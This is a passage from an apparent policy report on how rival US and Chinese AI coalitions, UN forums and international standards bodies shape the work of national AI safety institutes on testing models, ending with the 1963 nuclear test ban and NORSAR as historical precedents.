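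Summit hosts have had their most lasting effect by starting work that they and their partners could continue without the next host's approval. AISI, the Network and the safety report all survived the Paris and New Delhi summits. The standards that AISI is due to publish before the Miami summit could also last. If the G20 leaders never mentioned them, other institutes could still adopt them through the Network, but American and Chinese developers would have less reason to use them.

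## Rival coalitions, the UN and the choice of forum

Middle-power hosts brought both great powers to the same summits. In 2026 Washington and Beijing also recruited countries into separate AI coalitions, and the UN opened a forum to every state. A government can now take an AI question to several bodies, and will usually prefer the one most likely to give the result it wants, a practice known as forum shopping. This might let a middle power bargain with both great powers for better terms, but it might also let the great powers keep AI safety away from any body that would test their models strictly.

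### Choosing a forum and founding a rival

Forum shopping is possible only when several bodies deal with the same subject and no higher authority settles conflicts between them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor (2004) described such an arrangement in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. Countries negotiated over who controls the genes of crops and wild plants in forums including a UN food agency, a biodiversity treaty and trade talks. Developing countries with many native plants won recognition of national control in the biodiversity treaty, while industrial countries with seed and drug companies secured patent protection through trade rules. The resulting rules were not fully consistent, and governments put off resolving many of the conflicts until they had to apply the rules at home.

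*Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch 2007) looks at countries that can take the same complaint to a regional trade body or to the global one. They want to win, but they also care about the precedent. A global ruling can help the winner against many more countries than a regional one, which affects only a few neighbours, but it can also hurt the winner later. Nobody issues rulings on AI tests, so the parallel is loose, but the same calculation applies. The United States might accept a demanding test in a private exchange with China and refuse it at the UN, where 191 other governments could then expect American companies to pass it.

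In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), Daniel Drezner doubts that weaker states gain from having many forums. He argues that with one main body, everyone knows where to find the rules and can see who breaks them. When there are several bodies, a government that breaks one rule can often point to another that allows what it did. Keeping up with several bodies also takes lawyers, diplomats and technical staff, and great powers have more of these.

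A dissatisfied state can also found a new body to challenge an old one. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) call this "competitive regime creation" in *Contested Multilateralism*. The founder can write the rules and choose whom to invite, whereas a state that shops among existing forums has to accept their rules and members. But the founder has to persuade others to join, and the new body may draw money and attention away from the old one for years. Middle powers can do this too. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewables.

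### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains, covering critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. All but Israel also belong to the network of safety institutes.

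Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined around the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to Tabassi and colleagues. That brought the total to 24, and Italy became the 25th partner in July. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States encourages them to run joint projects and coordinate export controls.

It is unclear how much money the initiative has. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small site that follows US federal agencies, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department proposed up to $50 million for the most concrete project, a platform for checking cargo, beginning in Panama. That maximum is five times what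 Congress gave CAISI, although the government listed the programme's total funding as $0 in its grants listing.

At the June summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on "AI opportunity", which commits them only to a shared, pro-growth outlook. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports that he also called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". An official with these views is unlikely to propose using Pax Silica for safety testing.

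Ten governments went further on 15 November with the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups. The signatories include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, but not the EU. One group will deal with technology security and resilience. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the signatories want to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. An institute that tests how easily someone could misuse or steal a model could contribute to that, but nothing published so far gives it a role.

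Some members want Pax Silica to secure their access to American models. At a July meeting of policy specialists summarised by Tabassi and colleagues, participants said that many signatories wanted reassurance on this point after the US government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5. Membership had not helped them in June, when Britain lost the model and got no exemption despite having belonged for six months. The EU signed on 25 June, while the export controls were still in force. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as being about silicon supply chains and opportunities for European business. Washington lifted the controls for everyone five days later, so the EU's signature probably had nothing to do with it.

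### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Uzbekistan, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service. No Western country signed. WAICO will be based in Shanghai.

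WAICO's subject is closer to the institutes' work than Pax Silica's is. Kemelova (2026), in *Experts*, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, wanted countries to coordinate their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Members could use that remit to agree on how to test a model. Qi and Yin (2026) write in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that WAICO aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. If officials learn to assess AI on these courses, Chinese tests could spread without any formal agreement.

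WAICO has not announced a testing programme, however. Speakers at the July meeting thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had so far helped other countries build capacity mostly by releasing open models. That same month, the state-backed Chinese testing body CAICT launched an international call to pool methods for evaluating models, but at a UN agency's summit in Geneva rather than through WAICO. WAICO did not yet exist, as its founders met a week later, but CAICT may also have wanted Western partners, which WAICO lacks.

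There is also no sign that WAICO's members get better access to Chinese models. Anyone can download the open ones. That could change. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. If Beijing imposed these limits but exempted WAICO's members, an institute in London or Tokyo would lose its main substitute for closed American models, and joining WAICO would become much more attractive.

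### The letter telling 35 governments to choose

The State Department addressed its draft letter against rival initiatives to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement, and Reuters reported on it on 14 August. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a line from the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not name China, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

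The threatened penalty was exclusion from the American coalition. For a country that has received little from Pax Silica, exclusion would matter mainly as a warning that Washington might later restrict its access to chips or models too.

Washington had not sent the letter by 7 September, according to Azattyq Asia, and there is no public evidence that it has done so since. Officials may have held it back to avoid a quarrel before Xi's visit to Washington that month, or because they thought the leak had already conveyed the message. Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, also reportedly expressed concern in Kazakhstan's capital in late August about the country's membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. Kazakhstan's reply is not public.

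Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both coalitions, three weeks apart. Its officials did not comment publicly on the letter, but they kept working with China. Four days after the Reuters report, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Around the end of the month, President Tokayev praised WAICO and told China's state news agency that Kazakhstan's views on fair access to technology were in line with China's. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* confirms that Kazakhstan still belonged to both coalitions in late October.

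Uzbekistan, which had joined only the Chinese organisation, also resisted choosing. A presidential aide, Bobur Khodjaev, said the country wanted both American chips and models and the much cheaper Chinese ones. China's embassy in Washington told the United States to stop sowing discord.

Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada had not joined WAICO, so they had no membership to give up. The letter might still discourage their institutes from working with Chinese testers, but Singapore's behaviour suggests it has had little such effect. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration only three days before its digital regulator's November meeting in Beijing. Washington seems to object much more to countries joining China's organisation than to their doing technical work with Chinese bodies.

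### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that all 193 member states could discuss the subject with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of the session's four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and another included human oversight of AI systems. Testing therefore fell within the agenda, but the session did not set up any tests or give safety institutes a formal role.

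In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the session, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. A country with few engineers and little computing power may reasonably think that somebody else should test frontier models. But its diplomats have as much right to speak as Britain's, so an institute that wants the UN to promote testing has to explain what poorer countries would get from it. An obvious offer would be help with testing AI in their own languages, which the network of institutes has already tried.

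The United States took part only at working level, sending Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, was also a civil servant, but a much more senior one who heads a Commission department. The American choice of speaker is a modest sign of low interest. Some specialists at the July discussion found the session abstract, and the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more, in New York in May 2027.

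The UN's scientific panel has a longer mandate of three years. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Their first report, presented in Geneva, warns that it may be too late to act by the time there is clear evidence of a danger. According to the report, the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

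An institute can reach more governments through this panel than through any coalition, because the panel reviews evidence for all 193 states and can include the institute's published results. But the panel cannot obtain a model for the institute. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, so the two reviews are less likely to contradict each other than Drezner's argument suggests. The panel plans a brief on how well different AI governance instruments work, to which the institutes could contribute evidence on testing.

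The UN is also the forum where a US-China agreement could most plausibly help. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two powers cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. If the SI Dialogue produced a common approach to such incidents, other governments could take it up at the UN, and the institutes would have a clearer problem to study.

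| Forum | Membership | Safety testing | Institutes' role | Effect on access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories | Not among its published subjects | None announced | None visible; founding members lost access in June |
| AI opportunity statement | 35 countries | No commitment | None announced | None visible |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Possible under its remit; no programme | None announced | None visible |
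| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | Safety discussed; no test programme | No formal role | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reviews evidence on risks and safeguards | Can supply published evidence | None |

### Playing one power off against the other

Kazakhstan best supports the claim that having many forums strengthens smaller states. The Turkish think tank ANKASAM argues that by belonging to both coalitions, the country gets the most access to two competing sets of technology without formally taking sides. American business in Kazakhstan continued after the letter leaked. On 2 October the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed an initial agreement with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, for a data centre. The minister responsible expects the wider site to hold 100,000 advanced chips and attract $10 billion of investment.

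But Firebird had signed framework agreements in June, before Kazakhstan joined WAICO. Showing that Kazakhstan played the two powers off against each other would require evidence that one improved its offer because of the other's. The known facts show only that Kazakhstan kept what it already had from both. It also has advantages that few states share, including minerals that Washington wants and a long border with China. Even so, its two national supercomputers run on American chips, and it had to wait for a US export licence before launching the first.

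A safety institute has less to bargain with than Kazakhstan, which wants chips, investment and models to build on, some of which China and the United States can each supply. AISI wants to examine particular American models before anyone else can use them, and China cannot offer a substitute. If Britain threatened to join WAICO unless American companies gave AISI earlier access, American officials would find the threat hard to believe. They would know that joining would bring AISI no Chinese model that it cannot already download, and might give Washington a reason to withhold more American ones.

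Middle powers can use the forums more successfully to spread a testing method. If the G20 ignores a method, the UN panel can still discuss its results, and Singapore can compare the method with Chinese ones without joining a Chinese-led organisation. This is forum shopping too, and it gives an institute some protection against losing influence. It does not help much with access to models, because the choice of forum does not change who controls them.

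### Avoiding strict tests

The opposite claim is that the great powers will choose whichever forum imposes the fewest obligations on them. The American record partly fits this claim. The United States puts its effort into a supply-chain coalition, sends an adviser to the UN's talks on governance and asks the G20 not to create new oversight bodies. China promotes an organisation in which it has the leading role and no member has the power to test Chinese models over their developers' objections.

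But nobody has proposed a strict test at any of these forums, so neither country has had to avoid one. The UN session would have ended without a testing programme even if Trump had attended. The United States has stayed in the network of institutes, which does more practical testing than any of the bodies in the table. The network's rules are undemanding too, since its members cannot require a developer to hand over a model. The American request to the G20 is better described as opposition within a forum than as a move to another one.

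Forum shopping in the strict sense could come later. Britain wants the G20 to support independent checks on developers. If that idea gained ground and Washington then insisted on discussing checks only with Beijing, forum shopping would be a much clearer motive. On Busch's argument about precedent, the SI Dialogue might then appeal to both governments because they could try out a strict test on each other without promising anyone else the same right.

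The EU's AI Act applies to a company that sells models in Europe, whichever coalition its home government joins. American membership of Pax Silica does not exempt OpenAI from a Commission information request, and China's membership of WAICO would not exempt a Chinese developer.

Drezner's point about the burden of many forums already applies. In about six weeks of the summer of 2026, governments could attend the G7 summit, the Pax Silica summit, the UN dialogue, two other UN gatherings in Geneva, China's AI conference in Shanghai and a series of Asia-Pacific ministerial meetings. A new commission of heads of state and executives, including leaders from Singapore and an Anthropic co-founder, also met in Geneva to discuss how AI could benefit the 2.2 billion people who are offline. Each meeting had a sensible purpose, but Japan's institute is small, and any expert it sends to Geneva or Shanghai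 cannot test models that week. The US State Department can staff all of these meetings, or send someone junior, with little effect on CAISI's work.

### Competition and agreement

Pax Silica and WAICO compete for members, so their effects on the institutes are not effects of a US-China agreement. The two governments have been talking and competing at the same time. In June the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Two months later the draft letter leaked. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Less than a week after the summit, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper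 Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

The rivalry might, for example, lead a Japanese institute to turn down joint work with a Chinese laboratory for fear of offending Washington. A closer US-China relationship could remove that fear, but it could also make both governments less eager to court partners. Members of Pax Silica probably have a better chance of getting a promise of continued access to American models while Washington still wants their help against China.

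## Standards bodies and who writes the tests

Pax Silica excludes China and WAICO excludes the United States, but both countries sit on the committees that write international technical standards. On the main AI committee, Singapore's vote counts as much as China's. A safety institute can therefore spread a testing method through a standard even when its government takes no part in US-China talks. But standards take years to write, and no safety institute is known to have turned one of its methods into a published standard.

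### From a test to a standard

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to do something, such as test a product. Most standards are voluntary, but buyers and regulators can give them force. A hospital can require a standard in a software contract, and a regulator can accept compliance with it as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. Whoever writes a testing standard can therefore affect how products are tested in places where they have no authority.

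The EU has a particularly clear route for giving standards legal effect. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a finished standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the law.

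International standards spread more loosely. The shared directives of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, let national members republish any international standard as a national one (ISO/IEC, 2026). The directives also allow material from many sources, including existing national standards and original research, so an institute's handbook could be the starting point for a draft.

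Experts take part through their national standards body, so AISI would have to work through the British one rather than submit its handbook and wait for a vote. The experts draft the text in a working group, and the committee's members comment on it until the chair judges that they have reached consensus. The chair has to hear "sustained opposition" from an important interest and try to resolve it, but can proceed without unanimity if that fails.

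International organisations can also contribute as liaisons, without a vote. ISO's list of liaisons to its AI committee includes the European Commission, the OECD and MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, but not the international network of safety institutes. Applying for liaison status would be an easy way for the institutes to see drafts early.

### How the ISO and IEC committee votes

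The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up their joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected at the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore.

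Each national body has one vote. Those that commit to active work are called participating members, and others may vote on drafts too. A draft standard goes out for a 12-week vote and passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If the committee then makes technical changes, it normally holds a final six-week vote with the same thresholds.

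Suppose that 30 participating members vote and nobody else does.

| For | Against | Share for | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| 22 | 8 | 73% | 27% | Fails |
| 23 | 7 | 77% | 23% | Passes |
| 24 | 6 | 80% | 20% | Passes |

The United States and China would need votes from six other countries to block a draft and from 21 others to pass one. Under the rule on technical comments, if two of the nine opponents in the top row gave no technical reasons, their votes would not count. The draft would then pass 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter against.

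The two-thirds condition matters when other national bodies vote as well. If participating members voted 13 to 7 in favour and ten other national bodies also voted in favour, the draft would fail because only 65% of participating members supported it, even though just 23% of all votes were against.

Middle powers as a group have more blocking power than the two great powers. ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 meeting, ten of them EU countries. If those 25 voted on an AI test, seven votes against would block it, so the EU countries could block it alone. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia together would be one vote short.

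A blocked draft may still be published, however. The committee can revise it or issue it as a technical specification, which has less authority and needs the approval of only two-thirds of the participating members who vote. The draft that failed by 21 votes to 9 would meet that threshold. A minority can therefore stop a test from becoming an international standard, but companies may still use it.

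### Singapore's proposal and the path from an institute

MLCommons reports that two SC 42 texts on testing have been published. ISO/IEC 42119-2 covers techniques for testing AI systems throughout their life, and 42119-3 covers ways of checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs. Both cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples. The texts concern AI systems in general, so a tester checking whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack will still need a more specific method.

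Singapore's proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is closer to the institutes' work. It covers benchmarks for generative AI and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Two Singaporean agencies, the digital regulator IMDA and EnterpriseSG, described it in April 2026 as the first international standard of its kind. It builds on IMDA's AI Verify toolkit and its handbook for testing applications based on language models.

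That handbook is the best example of a government testing method on its way to becoming a standard. The Network's July guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), also refers testers to it for guidance on how a business's aims should affect the choice of measure. For example, a company using AI to screen job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and each aim needs a different measure.

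The example has two weaknesses. IMDA wrote the handbook, not Singapore's safety institute, which is a separate body. The handbook also covers ordinary business applications, where the danger is a bad hiring decision rather than a model that can hack into a power station. Still, Singapore has shown how a middle power can do this. It wrote a method for domestic use, got its Network partners to refer to it, and took it to the international committee before either great power had proposed an equivalent there.

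The Network's own guide does not go that far. The AI Security Institute says future work will need coordination with standards bodies, which suggests that the members are aware of the gap.

### Europe's first standard under the AI Act

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Its national members are European standards bodies, so neither the United States nor China has a vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the organisations approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and a European consumer group helped draft it. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* names a German expert, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor.

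EN 18286 sets out how providers of high-risk AI should run a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard contains no test for frontier models. The EU relies instead on its Code of Practice, which requires evaluations of those models to be valid and reproducible. An institute that wants to influence how Europe tests frontier models would therefore probably do better to approach the AI Office than JTC 21.

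Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. A draft on how AI systems should keep logs went out for comment in May 2026, 15 months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). A draft on cybersecurity was eight months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*).

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft with enough support at the comment stage could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If a draft skips the vote, the committee leaves members' comments for the next version, so if an institute spots a flaw late, companies may adopt the standard before the committee fixes it.

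The delays also affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one reason companies faced a heavier burden than expected. An institute that helps finish a standard can therefore influence when companies have to comply, as well as how.

### Benchmarks at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has published more on benchmarks for large models than the other two bodies. Its Study Group 21 covers multimedia technology, which now includes work on AI models. ITU's *SG21* lists Noah Luo of the Chinese company Huawei as chair. The vice-chairs include officials from the British science ministry, which AISI is part of, and from ETRI, which houses South Korea's safety institute. Both institutes therefore have colleagues among the group's leaders, but there is no sign that they have promoted the institutes' methods.

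An ITU study group decides when a draft of such a text is ready, and member states and "sector members", which include companies, then have about four weeks to object. The ITU doesn't normally count national votes. The process can be quick, and the group approved one benchmark standard nine months after registering it in June 2024, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). The standard covers a model's understanding, reasoning, knowledge and reliability, among other things.

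A second standard sets out a general framework for assessing large models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* explains that it covers testing from planning to publishing the results, and that testers should consider security as well as accuracy and usefulness. This standard took 28 months. Another, on models that handle images and sound as well as text, followed in June 2026.

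These standards mostly help buyers compare products. Security is one heading among several, and a model could score well under all of them and still be able to help someone build a weapon. Another ITU group has started guidelines for a security benchmark, which might come closer to what the institutes test. ITU's *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025) shows that the group notified both Study Group 21 and SC 42.

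| Body | Who decides | Leading roles | Texts on testing advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | American secretariat; Singapore proposed 42119-8 | General texts on AI testing; proposal on generative AI |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | German convenor listed for EN 18286 | None among its main published standards |
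| ITU Study Group 21 | Member states and sector members, usually by lack of objection | Chair from Huawei | Benchmarks and a framework for general performance |

### An American draft and a Chinese initiative

CAISI published its main draft on evaluation, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes voluntary guidance for technical staff on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. CAISI drew on its work with leading American AI companies in writing the draft. The Network adopted much of the approach in less than six months, and its guide still cites the first public draft.

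The Network's guide advises testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but not always to give every model the same prompt. A fixed prompt allows a fair comparison of how models respond to it, but testers who want to find out what a model can do may have to adjust the prompt until the model performs at its best. A standard that required fixed prompts could therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

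CAISI has also worked on the statistics of AI testing. A model that answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly might do better or worse on 100 similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces NIST AI 800-3, which explains how to estimate a model's accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST researchers tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is, which let them measure the uncertainty more efficiently than with simpler methods.

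The American institute's guidance has changed subject since the institute was renamed CAISI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) covered how developers should stop people from deliberately misusing their models. The 2026 documents are about measurement, and CAISI expects to cover other kinds of evaluation later.

China's contribution has so far been less specific. At the ITU's AI summit in July 2026, CAICT, the state research institute that works with Singapore, called for evaluation methods to be pooled. The call's full name is the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems (Tabassi and colleagues). The agenda for a workshop at the summit on 8 July included ways to turn evaluation methods into standards (Future Ethics, 2026).

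Testers can follow CAISI's draft today, while CAICT's initiative is an invitation to build something together. But CAICT chose a forum that includes both great powers and has already published standards on the subject, whereas CAISI's draft has spread mainly through a network that excludes China. A Kenyan or Singaporean tester can use both, and neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have objected so far.

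Pooling benchmarks makes their questions more likely to end up in a model's training data. The Network's guide suggests keeping some questions or answers private. NIST went further in July with a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). The same problem applies to published standards, which can avoid it most easily by describing how to build a test without including the questions.

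### Where votes count for less

Much of the influence over a standard comes from the people who draft it, before the vote. MLCommons repeats a saying in the field that "standards are made by those in the room." SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, counts over 100 Chinese experts registered with SC 42. They have led six published standards and are leading five more. They also head the working groups on data and on computational methods, though neither has testing in its title.

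An institute as small as Japan's could send one or two people to a working group and would probably do best to choose a single project. A small team can have a large effect if it brings a finished method that others only have to correct, as Singapore has tried to do.

Companies can afford to send experts too, and they have an interest in tests their products will pass. The European Ombudsman has looked into a complaint about how the Commission handled questions on JTC 21, including its transparency and the range of its experts' backgrounds. Company experts also know things that nobody else does, such as how a model behaves during training. This conflict of interest matters most where few independent testers have the skill to challenge company experts, so an institute's staff would be most useful there.

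Speed is a more serious limit. ISO (2026) told its committees that from 5 October projects must reach approval within 36 months, with a single extension of up to a year for international standards. Over 36 months, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 200 times longer at the rate AISI estimated in February, or about 23 times longer at its slower estimate from November 2025. A standard that named particular tasks would be out of date by the time it appeared, but one that explained how to choose tasks, adjust prompts and report uncertainty could last.

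Because of these delays, people often settle on a common method without a vote. AISI's software Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot come with many benchmarks installed, and testers who use them tend to run those benchmarks in the format the software provides. Inspect has probably given AISI more influence over how others test models than any formal standard has. But such influence doesn't give companies a legal reason to use the same method, and it is easy to lose because a tester can switch software in an afternoon.

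### If Washington and Beijing agreed on a test

A joint US-China position would probably speed up work on general methods. Without one, the two countries' experts could spend years disputing definitions, and a chair would find it hard to overrule sustained opposition from either country. A joint position would also give other countries more reason to finish a standard, since the largest developers would be likely to use it.

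The two powers could also submit a finished text. ISO and IEC can publish an outside organisation's existing document as a "publicly available specification", and their new rules include a separate process for adopting existing standards. Other members would still have a say, but Washington and Beijing would already have made the document's main choices. Many governments might accept a mediocre test that both great powers supported over a better one that the main developers ignored.

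The choice of prompts, for example, could take away some of AISI's authority even if AISI kept its access and budget. The two governments might agree to test hacking ability with a fixed set of prompts, because the results would be easier to compare and the tests would reveal less about each side's techniques. If AISI then found a dangerous ability by adjusting the prompts, the developer could reply that its model had passed the international test.

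The most sensitive decisions may never reach a standards committee. If the United States and China agreed on how capable at hacking a model has to be before its developer must restrict it, they would probably treat the threshold as a security matter and tell their companies directly. SC 42's voting rules would then give middle powers no protection. Those rules protect them best on the methods that buyers and ordinary regulators use, where the two powers also have the least reason to negotiate in private.

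The SI Dialogue commits the two governments only to exchange views on risks and benefits, so they do not yet have a joint position that could speed up or settle standards work. If they look for a common method, the proposals already before SC 42 and the ITU will be the easiest place to start. Singapore would gain a good deal if American and Chinese experts improved its draft instead of writing their own.

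## Three older precedents: nuclear tests, bank capital and climate

The SI Dialogue is too new to show long-term effects on outside testers, but three older agreements have longer records. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, American and British regulators agreed on rules for bank capital in 1987, and the United States and China announced climate targets together in 2014. Each time, a wider group of countries was already working on the same problem.

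### The 1963 test ban

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed that a test deep underground, which releases no radioactive debris, could be detected only by its seismic waves. They designed a worldwide network of 180 "control posts" (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*), but nobody built it.

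In 1962 a committee of 18 nations took up a nuclear test ban but could not agree on inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then negotiated by themselves. They began on 15 July 1963 and three weeks later signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the treaty included no international verification, so each power relied on its own monitoring and intelligence. More than a hundred other states later joined the treaty, though they had not negotiated its text.

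The treaty gave foreign seismologists no role. UNIDIR argues that it also weakened the pressure for a complete ban, because campaigners had concentrated on radioactive fallout and the remaining tests took place underground, out of sight. But those tests kept seismologists in demand. The United States had begun a research programme to detect underground tests before the treaty, and by 1970 it had spent about $450 million on it.

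The two histories differ on why the powers left underground tests out. Ringdal and colleagues, who are seismologists, say the science needed to verify a ban did not yet exist. UNIDIR puts more weight on American weapons scientists, who tried to undermine the negotiations by publishing ingenious ways to hide a test. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist, gives UNIDIR's account some support in *The GSE Story*. Console thinks the network planned in 1958 would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4, detecting signals a tenth as strong. The powers could probably have had much better evidence if they had wanted to pay for it.

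### NORSAR and its American money

To improve its detection of nuclear tests, ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, turned to Norway, where the geology is good for recording Soviet tests. Under an agreement of 15 June 1968, the United States paid to build and run an array of seismometers there, 110 km across with 22 clusters of instruments. A new Norwegian institution called NORSAR operated it. The agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly, so scientists in other countries benefited too.

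American money also made NORSAR vulnerable to American priorities. In April 1976 ARPA proposed cutting the 22 clusters to three. The Norwegians went to Washington and kept seven, then used the spare instruments to try out a much smaller array. It could locate seismic events up to 3,000 km away by itself, which had previously required a network of stations. It became the model for stations in many countries.

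A second cut followed in the 1990s, after the US Congress decided that ARPA should stop developing and running experimental arrays because the technology was mature. NORSAR asked the Norwegian foreign ministry for ten million kroner a year, without success. It then presented its work as part of a programme on nuclear safety in the far north, which brought in 2.1 million kroner in 1995 and 8.2 million in 1998. The Norwegian government eventually replaced the American money, but only after NORSAR had found a domestic reason for the work.

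NORSAR also helped to settle a dispute between the two superpowers. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and for years some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. They based their suspicion on one type of seismic wave, the P-wave. NORSAR's scientists measured another type, Lg, and found that explosions in the southern part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan produced unusually large P-waves for their size. In 1988 each superpower let the other measure an explosion at its test site. NORSAR's reading of the Soviet explosion, taken about 4,000 km away, was consistent with the limit.

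Ringdal and colleagues write that the controversy then disappeared. Ringdal had helped make the Lg measurements, and the superpowers' own instruments at the test sites must have mattered too. Still, this is the best example in the three cases of a bilateral agreement creating work for a third country's technical body. Neither superpower had appointed NORSAR as a referee, and one of them provided most of its funding.

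### The Group of Scientific Experts

A meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973 convinced two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The minutes of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976) record Sweden's formal proposal, and the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. A Swede chaired it, and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR became its scientific secretary, although Norway was only an observer at the conference. American, Soviet and British scientists took part.

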